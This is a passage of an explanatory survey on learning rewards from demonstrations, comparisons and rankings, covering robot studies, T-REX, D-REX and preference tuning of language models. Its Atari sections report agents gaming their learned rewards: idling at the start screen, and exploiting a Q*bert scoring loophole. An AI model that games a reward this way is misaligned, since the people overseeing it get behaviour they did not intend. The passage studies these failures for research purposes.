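A demonstration can also mislead the robot if the person attended to only part of the task. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone teaching a robot to carry a mug of coffee, who carefully avoids a laptop but pays little attention to how close the arm comes to people. A robot that assumes the person took equal care over everything will draw wrong conclusions from this neglect, and must then use its first comparisons to correct them.

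Their robot therefore adjusts its starting belief before asking anything. It estimates which features the person handled with care from the variation in the demonstrations. It keeps what it learned about those features and returns to complete uncertainty about the neglected ones. A language model judges which objects are irrelevant to the task, and the robot assumes that their weights are close to zero. Since most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, choosing questions by information gain leads the robot to ask about them. The robot also tells the person which features to focus on when answering.

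Merker and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks with a robot arm, starting from 10 demonstrations. With few comparisons, the adjusted belief improved on the standard method by up to 30.8%. In a study with real people, the adjusted belief and the explanations each helped the robot recover the reward, and combining them helped more. So demonstrations can still come first even when the person giving them was inattentive, but the robot should not rely on everything it infers from them.

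### Whether a demonstration is worth its cost

The theorem compares two orders for the same set of answers, so it doesn't establish whether to ask for a demonstration at all. In DemPref's simulations, a demonstration saved between 10 and 25 comparisons. Those comparisons would take one or two minutes at five seconds each, or 8 to 19 minutes at 45 seconds each, the waiting time in the Fetch study. A demonstration saves time only if it takes less time than the comparisons it replaces. The simulated demonstrations came from a program that optimised the true reward, so a person's demonstration may save fewer comparisons. The best kind of feedback depends on how reliably people give it.

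### Learning from both at once

A robot that holds a belief over a few weights retains what it learned from a demonstration, because each later answer only multiplies the existing probabilities. A neural network that trains first on demonstrations and then on comparisons may lose some of what it learned from the demonstrations. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) therefore introduces LEOPARD, a method that trains on both at the same time. LEOPARD treats a good demonstration as better than everything the agent has done so far, and a failed one as worse. It can also use a ranking of the demonstrations. The network learns to reproduce all these orderings together with the person's comparisons.

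In four simulated tasks, LEOPARD clearly outperformed both the usual method of learning from demonstrations first and then comparisons, and another method that combines the two. Part of its advantage may come from the rankings of the demonstrations, which the other methods could not use.

No single mix of feedback was best for LEOPARD. Good demonstrations alone worked best for landing a spacecraft and making a four-legged robot walk, while demonstrations and comparisons together worked best for making a two-legged robot run. On a grid with a cliff, adding failed demonstrations to the mix gave the best result. All the feedback was synthetic, and the good demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, so they were probably better than what most people would provide.

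*MAVRL* (2026) presents another method for combining types of feedback and shows on a small grid why a mix can help. Demonstrations left little uncertainty along the expert's path but a lot elsewhere. Comparisons covered more of the grid but sometimes led the method to assign high reward to squares the agent often passed through on the way to better ones. Combining the two reduced both problems.

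### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues argue that their stopping rule is optimal. The robot stops when no question would give enough information to justify asking it. The information from different answers overlaps, so a question asked later gives, on average, no more information than it would now. If no single question is worth asking, no series of questions is either.

This holds if the robot fixes the series in advance, but a robot that adapts its questions to the answers can do better. Suppose its owner cares about either noise or brightness, and wants that property either high or low. The robot can ask which property matters, and the owner answers correctly 89% of the time. It can also ask whether one of them should be high or low, and the answer is correct if the owner cares about that property and random if not. At first, either question gives 0.5 bits of information. Once the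 owner has named a property, asking about its level gives 0.89 bits. If every question costs 0.6 bits, a robot following the rule stops at once, which is too early, because the two questions together would give 1.39 bits at a cost of 1.2. In simulations, the robot still stopped close to the best point in all four tasks, after Bıyık and colleagues had tuned the costs on a separate group of simulated people.

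A robot can also stop asking for feedback when it expects to act well, even if still unsure about the weights. In *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, Larian, Belsare and colleagues let a robot check its likely regret after each piece of feedback. It draws many reward functions from its current belief and calculates how much its planned behaviour would lose under each. If the regret is below a chosen limit in, say, 95% of cases, the robot has enough feedback.

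On a simulated grid, they compared this rule with one that stops when the robot is sufficiently certain about the weights. The regret rule was better at recognising when the robot had enough feedback, whether it learned from demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or emergency stops. But both rules were almost useless with emergency stops.

Demonstrations brought the estimated upper limit on regret close to zero after four examples. With comparisons, the limit was still clearly above zero after almost 40. But the robot did not select these comparisons, so the result does not show how many well-chosen comparisons it would have needed.

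The regret rule also accounts only for the environment in which the robot calculates its regret. Under this rule, the household robot would stop asking after one demonstration of A, even though it still could not choose between B and C.

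## What people can show and what they can judge

Most of the experiments so far used simulated people, whose errors followed the noisy choice formula. Real people make other errors too, and the case for comparisons often depends on people making fewer errors when they judge a behaviour than when they produce one. For example, someone who can't steer a robot arm around a glass can still see that the robot knocked it over. This holds for many tasks, but it is an empirical claim, and the tasks that are hardest to check are where it is least likely to hold.

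### Steering a robot

Bıyık argues that demonstrations fall short of what people want because robots are hard to steer and have many joints, and because people have cognitive limits. Recent studies of robot control show how much the steering matters.

Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, had people control a simulated arm with a five-fingered hand by moving their own hand in front of a sensor. The task was to put a mug in a box within 19 seconds. Everyone first practised for at least ten minutes and until they had succeeded 20 times. Novices then succeeded in 320 of 600 attempts, and experts in 360 of 400. The novices presumably wanted the mug in the box as much as the experts did, so the gap reflects skill and is not evidence about their goals.

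Another group of novices saw the robot's hand as a set of dots, with those on the thumb and index finger highlighted, and succeeded in 441 of 600 attempts. Each group had only six people, and their success rates varied widely, so chance could explain this improvement.

What people can show also depends on the controls. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), Vanc, Behrens and colleagues asked eight people to teach a real robot arm three tasks by moving it by hand, using a joystick and making hand gestures. The robot then replayed the recorded movements. The table gives the share of replays that succeeded and the average length of a demonstration.

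| Task | Guiding by hand | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a peg | 88%, 17 s | 99%, 26 s | 93%, 38 s |
| Touch a point with a probe | 83%, 20 s | 80%, 39 s | 72%, 42 s |
| Wrap a cable | 58%, 24 s | 53%, 65 s | 49%, 75 s |

Most failures came from handling errors, such as a slipping grasp, and few from misunderstanding the goal. Joystick users also had to split each movement into separate shifts and rotations. A learner that treats every movement as a deliberate choice might infer that users prefer to stop before turning, and more demonstrations with the same joystick would only strengthen that inference.

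Other interfaces cause similar trouble. In *Comparing Alternate Modes of Teleoperation for Constrained Tasks* (2019), people found controlling every joint directly the most mentally demanding. In *Point and Go* (2025), users who had to switch an assistive arm between control modes often struggled to find the input they wanted.

Comparisons avoid these problems because nobody has to steer. That may be why Palan and colleagues' participants preferred the system that needed fewer demonstrations, and why the people in Ghosal and colleagues' study were more reliable at comparing than at demonstrating.

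### Driving and being driven

People can be good at a task and still demonstrate something other than what they want from a machine. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) recorded 15 students driving a 9.6-mile course in a simulator. On a later day, the same students rode as passengers while a simulated autonomous car drove through four of the same situations. They experienced each situation in four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another student's. The researchers didn't tell them that one style was their own, and changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings to make it harder to recognise.

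The researchers scored how defensive each driving style was from features such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed at junctions. Overall, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). The difference was significant in only two of the four situations, and in one of the others the students on average preferred a slightly more aggressive style than their own.

The students were not aware of the mismatch. In each situation, 80% to 93% of them preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. One student remarked that a car replaying their own driving had left more room than they would have.

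These demonstrations may contain no errors. A driver knows what the car is about to do and a passenger doesn't, so the best driving style for one can differ from the best for the other. Estimating β would not help a learner here, because the demonstrations consistently indicate the wrong objective. Comparisons help because they let the person judge the driving as a passenger.

The study found that people's demonstrations disagree with their ratings as passengers. It concludes that the demonstrations mislead because it treats the ratings as what passengers really want. This is reasonable for a car that will carry passengers, although the students sat in front of a projection screen, felt no motion and had only four styles to choose from.

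### Risk

When outcomes depend on chance, people often don't choose the option with the highest average reward. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, asked 30 people to imagine they were driving to return a rental car when a traffic light turned yellow. If they stopped, they would pay a fine for returning the car late. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. With a 5% chance of red, accelerating cost $25 on average, which was less than the late fine, but most people chose to stop. When one option was much better than the other, they picked it 93% of the time, which shows that they understood the task.

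Ten people then stacked cups with a robot in the laboratory. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points. People built the stable tower in 75% of trials. No value of β can explain this, because the noisy choice formula never gives the option with the lower average reward more than a 50% chance.

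Kwon and colleagues explain it with cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people perceive rewards and probabilities in distorted form. If R points feel like R^0.9, for example, the certain 20 points feel like 14.8 and a 20% chance of 105 points feels like 13.2, so the stable tower seems better. The model predicted people's choices much more accurately than the noisy choice formula did. The laboratory result may also have a simpler explanation, because people learned how often the tower collapsed from only ten practice trials. Anyone who tried the unstable tower five times had a one in three chance of seeing it fall every time.

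This evidence counts against comparisons as much as against demonstrations, because people were choosing between two options. Whether a driver stops at the light or says that stopping is better, a learner that assumes the driver cares about average cost will overestimate how much they mind the ticket or underestimate how much they mind the late fine. It is also debatable whether stopping is a mistake. If people dislike risk for its own sake, the learner's assumption is wrong.

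### Comparing clips with the best that was possible

The methods in earlier sections assume that a person who compares two clips of behaviour adds up the reward in each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how far each clip departs from the best decisions available. They call this the clip's regret. It is the reward lost through the decisions in the clip, not through acting on a wrongly learned reward function. If nothing depends on chance, it is

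$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{reward in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

where V* is the most reward the agent could collect from a given state onwards. The regret model puts this quantity, with a minus sign, into the noisy choice formula.

Suppose Nora, the cyclist, is ten minutes from work on a quiet path and watches two clips of the next two minutes. In one she rides towards work, and in the other she rides away from it. Each minute has a reward of −0.1, so both clips have a total reward of −0.2, and the usual model predicts that she is equally likely to prefer either. But she ends the first clip eight minutes from work and the second twelve minutes away. The first has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 0.4, so at β = 1 the regret model predicts that she will prefer the first clip 60% of the time.

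To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people to manage a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each step on a road cost $1 or $2. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. Knox and colleagues had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people after they removed those who had misunderstood the task or preferred hitting a sheep.

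They measured how well each model predicted answers it had not been fitted to, using a loss that is 0.69 for guessing and lower for better predictions. The loss was 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model. The regret model predicted better, but it closed only about a sixth of the gap between guessing and perfect prediction, compared with a tenth for summed reward. Another test also favoured the regret model. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more.

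The choice of model mattered most when there were few comparisons. The regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the summed-reward model with roughly 18 to 90 comparisons, but both always did with 180 or more. Knox and colleagues had collected some of these comparisons to help the summed-reward model; without them, that model led to behaviour worse than random.

A person who compares two poor clips may still judge them against the best behaviour, even if the algorithm never shows it. If Nora's app assumes that she only adds up rewards, it may conclude that she enjoys riding towards her office. And if she has never heard of the river path, she may judge a clip that turns towards it as a detour. With comparisons, as with demonstrations, the learner may therefore have to guess which alternatives the person had in mind.

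This problem largely disappears when people compare complete trajectories. If both trajectories start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance, the two models make identical predictions. The problem therefore doesn't affect the comparisons of Nora's three routes and Alice's three flights, but it does affect comparisons of the short clips in Christiano and colleagues' study.

If people judge clips by adding up rewards, comparing clips of equal length also can't reveal a constant added to every minute's reward. The app could then learn that each minute of cycling is worth +0.1 instead of −0.1 and plan a ride that never ends. In Knox and colleagues' experiments, the summed-reward model did catastrophically badly for this reason unless they corrected for it. Under the regret model, people's answers would differ between the two rewards, because the rewards imply different best behaviour.

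If its owner judged clips by regret, the household robot could also learn whether to choose B or a coin toss between A and C. An error-free ranking of the three doesn't settle that choice. An owner who judges decisions would prefer a clip in which the robot takes the toss to one in which it chooses B, even if the toss ends in C, because the toss has the higher average reward. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind always determine the optimal policies.

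It is less clear that people would answer this way. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or its outcome, and that training and the design of the questions influence which one they judge. Their van task involved no chance, so it did not test this. If they are right, people could give opposite answers to "which clip is better?" and "which driver chose better?" about the same two clips.

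### What makes a comparison hard

Nora can easily compare the river path with the back streets, but the app learns nothing from her answer because the river path is better on both features. The main road and the back streets are bad in different ways, so to compare them she has to weigh twenty minutes against a kilometre in traffic. A learner that already knows which features are good and which are bad can learn only from questions that involve such a trade-off. The noisy choice formula treats all pairs with the same reward gap as equally difficult, but people may well find it harder to weigh different kinds of faults than to pick the worse of two similar ones.

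People also change over a session. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, cite earlier research showing that people who teach machines tire, give too much positive feedback and shift their ratings over time. Comparisons partly protect against shifting ratings, because a stricter standard applied equally to both options leaves their order unchanged. They don't protect against the errors people make when tired, and a judge whose accuracy falls from 90% to 75% gives only about a third as much information per answer.

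A change in what the person cares about is harder to handle. If Nora starts the session worried about being late and ends it worried about traffic, her early and late answers come from different reward functions. A learner that assumes a single reward function will treat the conflict between them as careless mistakes.

### Time, effort and satisfaction

Koppol and colleagues compared how people experience different ways of teaching. They had 72 people teach a simulated spacecraft to land and another 72 teach a program to caption images. Everyone tried four kinds of feedback: demonstrating, comparing two options, giving a thumbs up or down, and marking the best part or the part that best justified the caption.

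In the landing task, comparisons took significantly longer than demonstrations, and people felt less confident about them. They liked demonstrating best, followed by comparing. In the captioning task, they liked giving a thumbs up or down best, then comparing, then writing a caption themselves, although they felt most confident about their own captions. Marking the best part was the least popular in both tasks and the most frustrating, and it is also a form of judgement, so judging is not always easy.

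The study measured how confident people felt rather than how good their answers were, so it does not show which kind of feedback was most accurate. The spacecraft also had only four controls, which makes it far easier to steer than a robot hand.

Comparisons take longer when the recordings are longer. Christiano and colleagues' judges were quick, but their clips were very short. In Vanc and colleagues' cable task, guiding the arm by hand took 24 seconds. Watching two recordings of that length at normal speed would take 48 seconds and yield at most one bit of information. A demonstration with the joystick took about 65 seconds, so watching the two hand-guided recordings would be quicker than giving one. Showing complete trajectories avoids the ambiguity of clips but makes comparisons slower.

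### Saying what should change

A comparison shows which option a person prefers but not why. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a robot instead shows one trajectory and the person says how it should change, for instance that the arm should move farther from the stove.

To use such a remark, the robot needs to connect words with movements. Hirota and colleagues trained one neural network to turn trajectories into lists of numbers and another to do the same with sentences. The training made the numbers for a sentence point in the same direction as the difference between the numbers for the two trajectories it compared. When a user comments on a trajectory, the robot adds the sentence's numbers to the trajectory's numbers, and the sum represents an imaginary, improved trajectory.

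The robot then learns from two kinds of comparison. It assumes that the improved trajectory is better than the one it showed, and that this improvement is better than those other remarks would have led to, since the user could have mentioned speed but chose to mention the stove. This treats the remark as a choice among possible remarks, much as Jeon and colleagues treat other kinds of feedback.

Ten people tried the method on a robot arm that had to take a spoon from a hook while avoiding a pan. Each gave 20 remarks and 20 ordinary comparisons. Remarks took 11.3% less time on average, even though people had to type them, because they watched one trajectory instead of two and did not have to choose between near-equal options. Users' scores for the language method were 23.9% higher on average. Nine of the ten found it time-efficient, while only one said so of comparisons. Eight were satisfied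 with the convenience of comparisons, and six with that of the language method.

The advantage may be smaller against well-chosen comparisons, because this test used random ones. Hirota and colleagues also had to train the language method first, on a few hundred trajectories and sentences about speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon, so it may not understand a remark about anything else.

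In a further version, the robot chooses which trajectory to show next. It predicts the user's remark by assuming that the remark will suggest a change from the trajectory on the screen towards the user's best one. Like the regret model, this method is based on the assumption that people judge an imperfect behaviour with a better one in mind.

### When judging takes as much knowledge as doing

People can easily judge behaviour when its quality is visible in the result. Anyone can see whether a mug is in a box, for example. Other tasks are harder to judge outright but still allow easy comparisons. A courier may have to search an enormous number of possibilities to find the shortest route through 50 towns, but only has to add up the distances to compare two given routes. Confirming that a route is the shortest can be as hard as finding it. This is a good argument for asking people to compare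 two imperfect options instead of asking for the best one.

The argument fails when quality depends on what happens next. Any chess player can see who won a game, but to judge which of two moves is better halfway through, they need to know how the game would continue after each. They would need the same knowledge to choose a good move themselves. The regret formula includes this requirement through the term V*, the value of a position under the best play from there on. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can recognise optimal behaviour. This assumption is less true where people lack expertise, and it resembles the assumption that people can demonstrate optimal behaviour.

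People who judge language models often have the chess player's problem, because they see an answer but not what happens to the person who acts on it. To compare two repairs to a computer program, they have to predict how each version will behave. To notice that a summary omits something important, they need to know what was in the original. Judges who could not have written either of two answers themselves may not be able to tell the correct one from the wrong one.

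The user studies above provide little evidence about such cases, because people could see whether the robot had done its task. Muslimani and colleagues' 2025 study is more relevant, since even people with experience in reinforcement learning often misjudged which of two reward functions was better until they saw how well each matched an expert's ranking.

Adding judges can make the majority less accurate. Suppose a wrong answer reads better than a correct one, and each judge independently has a 40% chance of spotting the error. Judges who spot it choose the correct answer, and the rest choose the better-written one. A single judge is then right 40% of the time, a majority of eleven 25%, and a majority of 101 only 2%. As with the two towers, no value of β can represent this, so a learner that relies on the noisy choice formula will assign more and more probability to the wrong answer being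 better. High agreement between judges, such as Kaufmann and colleagues report for language models, does not rule this out, because judges who miss the same error also agree.

Asking these judges for demonstrations would not solve the problem, because someone who cannot spot an error may well make it too. An expert could help by demonstrating or by judging. Where no expert is good enough, people can still judge results that are easy to check, such as who won the game or whether the repaired program runs. This works only if the result arrives in time and reflects what they care about.

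## Learning to do better than every example shown

Someone who can't produce good behaviour may still be able to rank a few bad attempts. Suppose the household robot has time to wash ten plates. Its owner steers it clumsily, and in her three demonstrations it washes one, two and three plates. A robot that imitates her will wash two plates, or three if it copies only her best attempt. If she also ranks the attempts, the robot can infer that more clean plates are better, and wash all ten.

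The ranking indicates which changes improve the behaviour, so an agent can keep making those changes beyond the best example. Since 2019 researchers have used this idea to train agents that outperform all of their examples. However, an agent trained this way can also continue well past the point where the person would want it to stop.

### Why imitation tends to stop at the demonstrator's level

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, trains an agent to predict what the demonstrator would do in each state, so the agent learns the demonstrator's mistakes too. If the mistakes are random, the agent may learn the usual action and avoid them, but the training doesn't reward it for improving on that action.

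Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar limit for a different reason. It looks for a reward function under which the demonstrations are close to optimal. If the owner could have washed ten plates but washed three, that reward function has to make the fourth plate not worth washing. Allowing for noisy choices helps with random errors, but if the owner runs out of time after three plates in every demonstration, her behaviour looks the same as that of someone who wants exactly three clean plates.

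### T-REX: a reward function from ranked failures

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method that looks for a reward function that explains why some demonstrations are better than others, without assuming that any of them is good.

T-REX starts with demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A neural network gives every state s a reward r̂(s), and a trajectory's reward is the sum over its states. Training adjusts the network to minimise

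$$L = -\sum_{i \prec j} \log \frac{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat r(s)}{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau_i} \hat r(s) + \exp \sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat r(s)}$$

where i ≺ j means that trajectory τⱼ ranks above τᵢ. Each fraction is the noisy choice formula with β = 1. If the network scores the better trajectory 1 higher than the worse one, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If it scores the better one 1 lower, the pair adds 1.31. Once the network is ready, ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent on its rewards.

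Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, which is very little data for training a neural network. T-REX therefore cuts thousands of short snippets out of the demonstrations and labels a snippet from a better demonstration as better than one from a worse demonstration. Some of these labels are wrong, because a worse demonstration can include stretches of good play. For most Atari games, T-REX also requires the snippet from the better demonstration to start no earlier in the game than the other snippet. This encourages the learned reward to rise as the game progresses, so it builds in some knowledge about games.

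The examples came from agents at early stages of training. The researchers hid the score from the reward network and ranked the examples twice, once by their true scores and once by the majority vote of six crowd workers on each pair.

| Game | Best example | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, crowd ranking | Pairs the crowd ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
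| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

T-REX beat its best example in seven of the eight games when given the true ranking, and in five when given the crowd's ranking. Two methods that imitate the examples nearly always scored below the average example. The table somewhat overstates T-REX's performance, because each score is the best of three training runs, and nobody could pick the best run without knowing the true score.

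Bad examples are also easier to beat. Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on demonstrations and 3,400 comparisons. These agents beat their best demonstration in only three of nine games, but their demonstrations were on average 38 times better than the ones T-REX received. The agents outscored T-REX in four of the seven games that both studies included.

T-REX also worked in three of five games when it learned from recordings of human novices, ranked by score. In Video Pinball it scored 20,000, compared with 4,210 for the best novice. It failed in Ms Pacman and Montezuma's Revenge, which, like Hero, involve finding a way through a maze and balancing several aims.

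Simulated robots had to move forward as fast as possible, and their results ranged from near-optimal to worse than the examples. A one-legged hopper whose best example covered 3.7 units of distance learned to cover 15.1, close to the 15.9 that an agent reached with the true reward. A four-legged robot covered only 7.3 units after learning from an example that covered 54.6. A two-legged cheetah was crawling in its worst set of examples, and with T-REX it learned to crawl faster. It travelled almost four times as far as the best example, but an agent with the true reward travelled four times as far as that. The cheetah agent had learned from the ranking that faster was better, and it became faster at the kind of movement it had seen.

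### D-REX: a ranking without anyone to rank

In another test, T-REX ranked a learning agent's attempts by when they were made, on the assumption that later ones were better. On most of the robot tasks, it did about as well as with the true ranking. Later in 2019, Brown and colleagues developed D-REX, which needs only unranked demonstrations.

D-REX first clones the demonstrator. It then replaces some of the clone's actions with random ones and assumes that attempts with less of this noise are better. For the Atari games, it used five noise levels, from 2% to 100%, and made 20 attempts at each. T-REX then learns a reward function from these 100 attempts.

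D-REX assumes that adding noise to the clone's actions makes it perform worse, which is reasonable if the clone is better than random. If the clone picks the best of many possible actions with probability q, then at noise level ε it makes about T(1 − q(1 − ε)) mistakes in T steps. With q = 0.6 and 1,000 steps, that is 400 mistakes without noise, 700 at 50% noise and 1,000 at 100%. D-REX learns to reward features of the behaviour that become rarer as the noise increases, penalise those that become more common, and ignore those that stay the same.

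| Game | Best example | D-REX | Fixed reward for staying alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best example in six of these seven games and in both robot tasks. Imitation sometimes exceeded the demonstrator's level too. On the hopper task, one imitation method scored 2,700, compared with 2,072 for D-REX and 1,168 for the best example. This method trains an agent until a classifier cannot distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's.

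The last column of the table shows scores for agents that Brown and colleagues trained with a fixed reward of 1 for every moment they stayed alive. In three games these agents also beat the best example, so a high score doesn't prove that an agent has inferred what the demonstrator was trying to do. D-REX's results in Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence of such inference, because it learned to play both games even though an agent can survive in them indefinitely by doing nothing.

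In early versions of D-REX, some agents stayed at the start screen and collected a small reward at every step. The researchers had to add four recordings of an agent doing nothing, ranked last, to show that inactivity was undesirable.

In Q*bert, the D-REX agent exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The T-REX agent had found a repeatable trick that none of its examples contained, luring an enemy off the edge of the board. Both count as successes by the game's score, but a person might not judge them that way.

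### A condition for beating the demonstrator

Brown and colleagues also proved when an agent is certain to outperform its demonstrator. Write J for the average true reward of a policy, with later rewards discounted by γ, and π* for the best policy. The agent beats the average demonstration if

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\text{demonstrations}) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\epsilon_{\max}}{1 - \gamma}$$

Here ε_Φ is the largest difference, on any one feature, between the agent's total and the best policy's total, and ε_max is the largest error of the learned reward in any state. The learned reward is a weighted sum of features, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1.

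The right-hand side is the most that the agent can lose compared with the best policy. The difference in features accounts for at most ε_Φ of this loss. The reward errors can make the best policy look worse and the agent's policy look better, each by up to ε_max per step, and dividing by 1 − γ adds this up over all steps. If the demonstrator loses more than the right-hand side, the agent must do better than the demonstrator.

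With γ = 0.99, a maximum reward error (ε_max) of 0.01 per step accounts for at most 2 of the agent's shortfall from the optimal return. If ε_Φ is 3, the agent is certain to beat any demonstrator whose return is more than 5 below the optimum. But ε_max covers every state, including those that no example visited. If the learned reward is wrong by 0.1 in a single unfamiliar state, the limit rises from 5 to 23. The theorem also doesn't depend on rankings, which help only if they make the learned reward more accurate. Brown and colleagues' other results, on how a ranking narrows the feasible region, give some reason to expect this. However, no ranking of the examples can show that the reward is accurate far away from them.

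### Training on wrong answers only

In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to language models. They considered tasks where nobody has a correct answer to imitate. If the shortest path through a network has length 5, for example, a path of length 8 is wrong, but less wrong than one of length 11. They collected pairs of wrong answers and trained Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to favour the less wrong answer in each pair.

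Language models also ranked the answers. In the most accurate method, GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 to 5, and the researchers kept only the 10% of pairs whose grades differed most. This ranking agreed with an objective measure of wrongness 71% of the time.

They trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference tuning that needs no separate reward function. DPO widens the gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, relative to the original model. After training on 4,000 pairs, the share of correct shortest paths rose from 14% to as much as 30%. In three other tasks, which tested factual knowledge, biographies and common sense, accuracy rose by 3 to 10 percentage points at best. The average gain across all tasks and ranking methods was 4.5 points. The model's confidence also matched its accuracy better on average.

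A more accurate ranking did not reliably help. When the researchers ranked the pairs by the objective measure, the model found only 18 to 23% of the shortest paths. If the model learned only from which answer in each pair was better, this ranking should have worked at least as well as GPT-4o's. The wide gaps between the answers chosen using GPT-4o's grades may have mattered more than the accuracy of the ranking. Chance may also have played a part, since each test set had only about 40 to 60 questions.

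Pairs that included a correct answer worked better overall than pairs of wrong answers. They raised accuracy by 13 points on average over three of the tasks, though they did slightly worse than pairs of wrong answers in the shortest-path task. Wrong answers are therefore most useful where correct ones are missing.

### Delta learning

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) generalises this idea. It claims that preference tuning can improve a model even if both responses in each pair are no better than the model's own, as long as the chosen response is better than the rejected one. The paper calls this difference in quality the delta.

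In one experiment, researchers took UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses from many models, and removed every response from a model rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the rest in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses cut its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same chosen responses, each paired with a worse one, raised the average to 64.5.

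The 0.6-point gain is small, and the damage from imitation is the larger finding. The supervision was also not entirely weak, because GPT-4, a strong judge, had scored the weak UltraFeedback responses used in this experiment.

Geng and colleagues isolated the effect in a controlled test, treating the number of bold section headings in a response as the quality to improve. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 headings on average when asked to include some. The researchers then trained it on responses with exact numbers of headings.

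| Training | Bold sections afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate responses with 9 | 24.6 |
| Imitate responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| Imitate responses with 2 | 2.9 |
| Prefer 3 over 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 over 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer 3 over 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three sections lowered its section count towards three, but training it to prefer three sections over two raised the count to 81. In the controls (the last two rows), reversing the pairs reversed the effect, and pairs with equal numbers of sections changed almost nothing. The increase therefore came from the difference between the paired responses, not from a side effect of DPO.

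Another test used general quality instead of headings. Llama 3.1 8B was trained to favour its own responses over those of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, so no training example was better than what it could already write. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When the researchers reversed the pairs, the score instead fell to 63.2, and when they trained the model to imitate its own responses, it fell to 62.7.

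### Matching a much more expensive recipe

Geng and colleagues then tried the method at full scale on Tülu 3, a leading open recipe for training language models. Its preference data contain responses from models with 70 billion parameters or more, and scoring them with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting model, but took every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from an even smaller one. They assumed that the larger model's response was better, so nobody judged the individual responses.

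| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Average after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The best of these cheap datasets matched the original on 11 benchmarks. The first one is more surprising, because the model learned something useful from the responses of a model that scored 11 points lower.

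However, a model that is "weak" on average can still be stronger on a particular test. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the Tülu model rose from 31.2 to 42.6, but Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1, so the gain may come from seeing better solutions. Instruction following is a clearer case of exceeding the examples, since on one test Qwen scored 64.0 and the Tülu model rose from 71.3 to 78.6. About a third of the total gain came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers.

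To find out which pairs work, the researchers made 21 datasets from seven Qwen models of different sizes. The gains grew with the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair, up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. Once the chosen responses were about as good as the model's own, better ones added little. Two datasets made the model worse, those that preferred the 72B model's responses over the 32B or 14B model's. DPO had lowered the probability of both responses in these pairs. Geng and colleagues suspect this did harm because both responses were much better than what the model could write.

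The assumption that the larger model's response is better matched GPT-4o's judgement 80.5% of the time, and using GPT-4o's judgements instead gave a similar average of 62.9. The recipe also worked on a second open model, OLMo 2 7B, raising its average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for the model's original preference data. The same team ran this test, so it is not an independent replication.

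### Why two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

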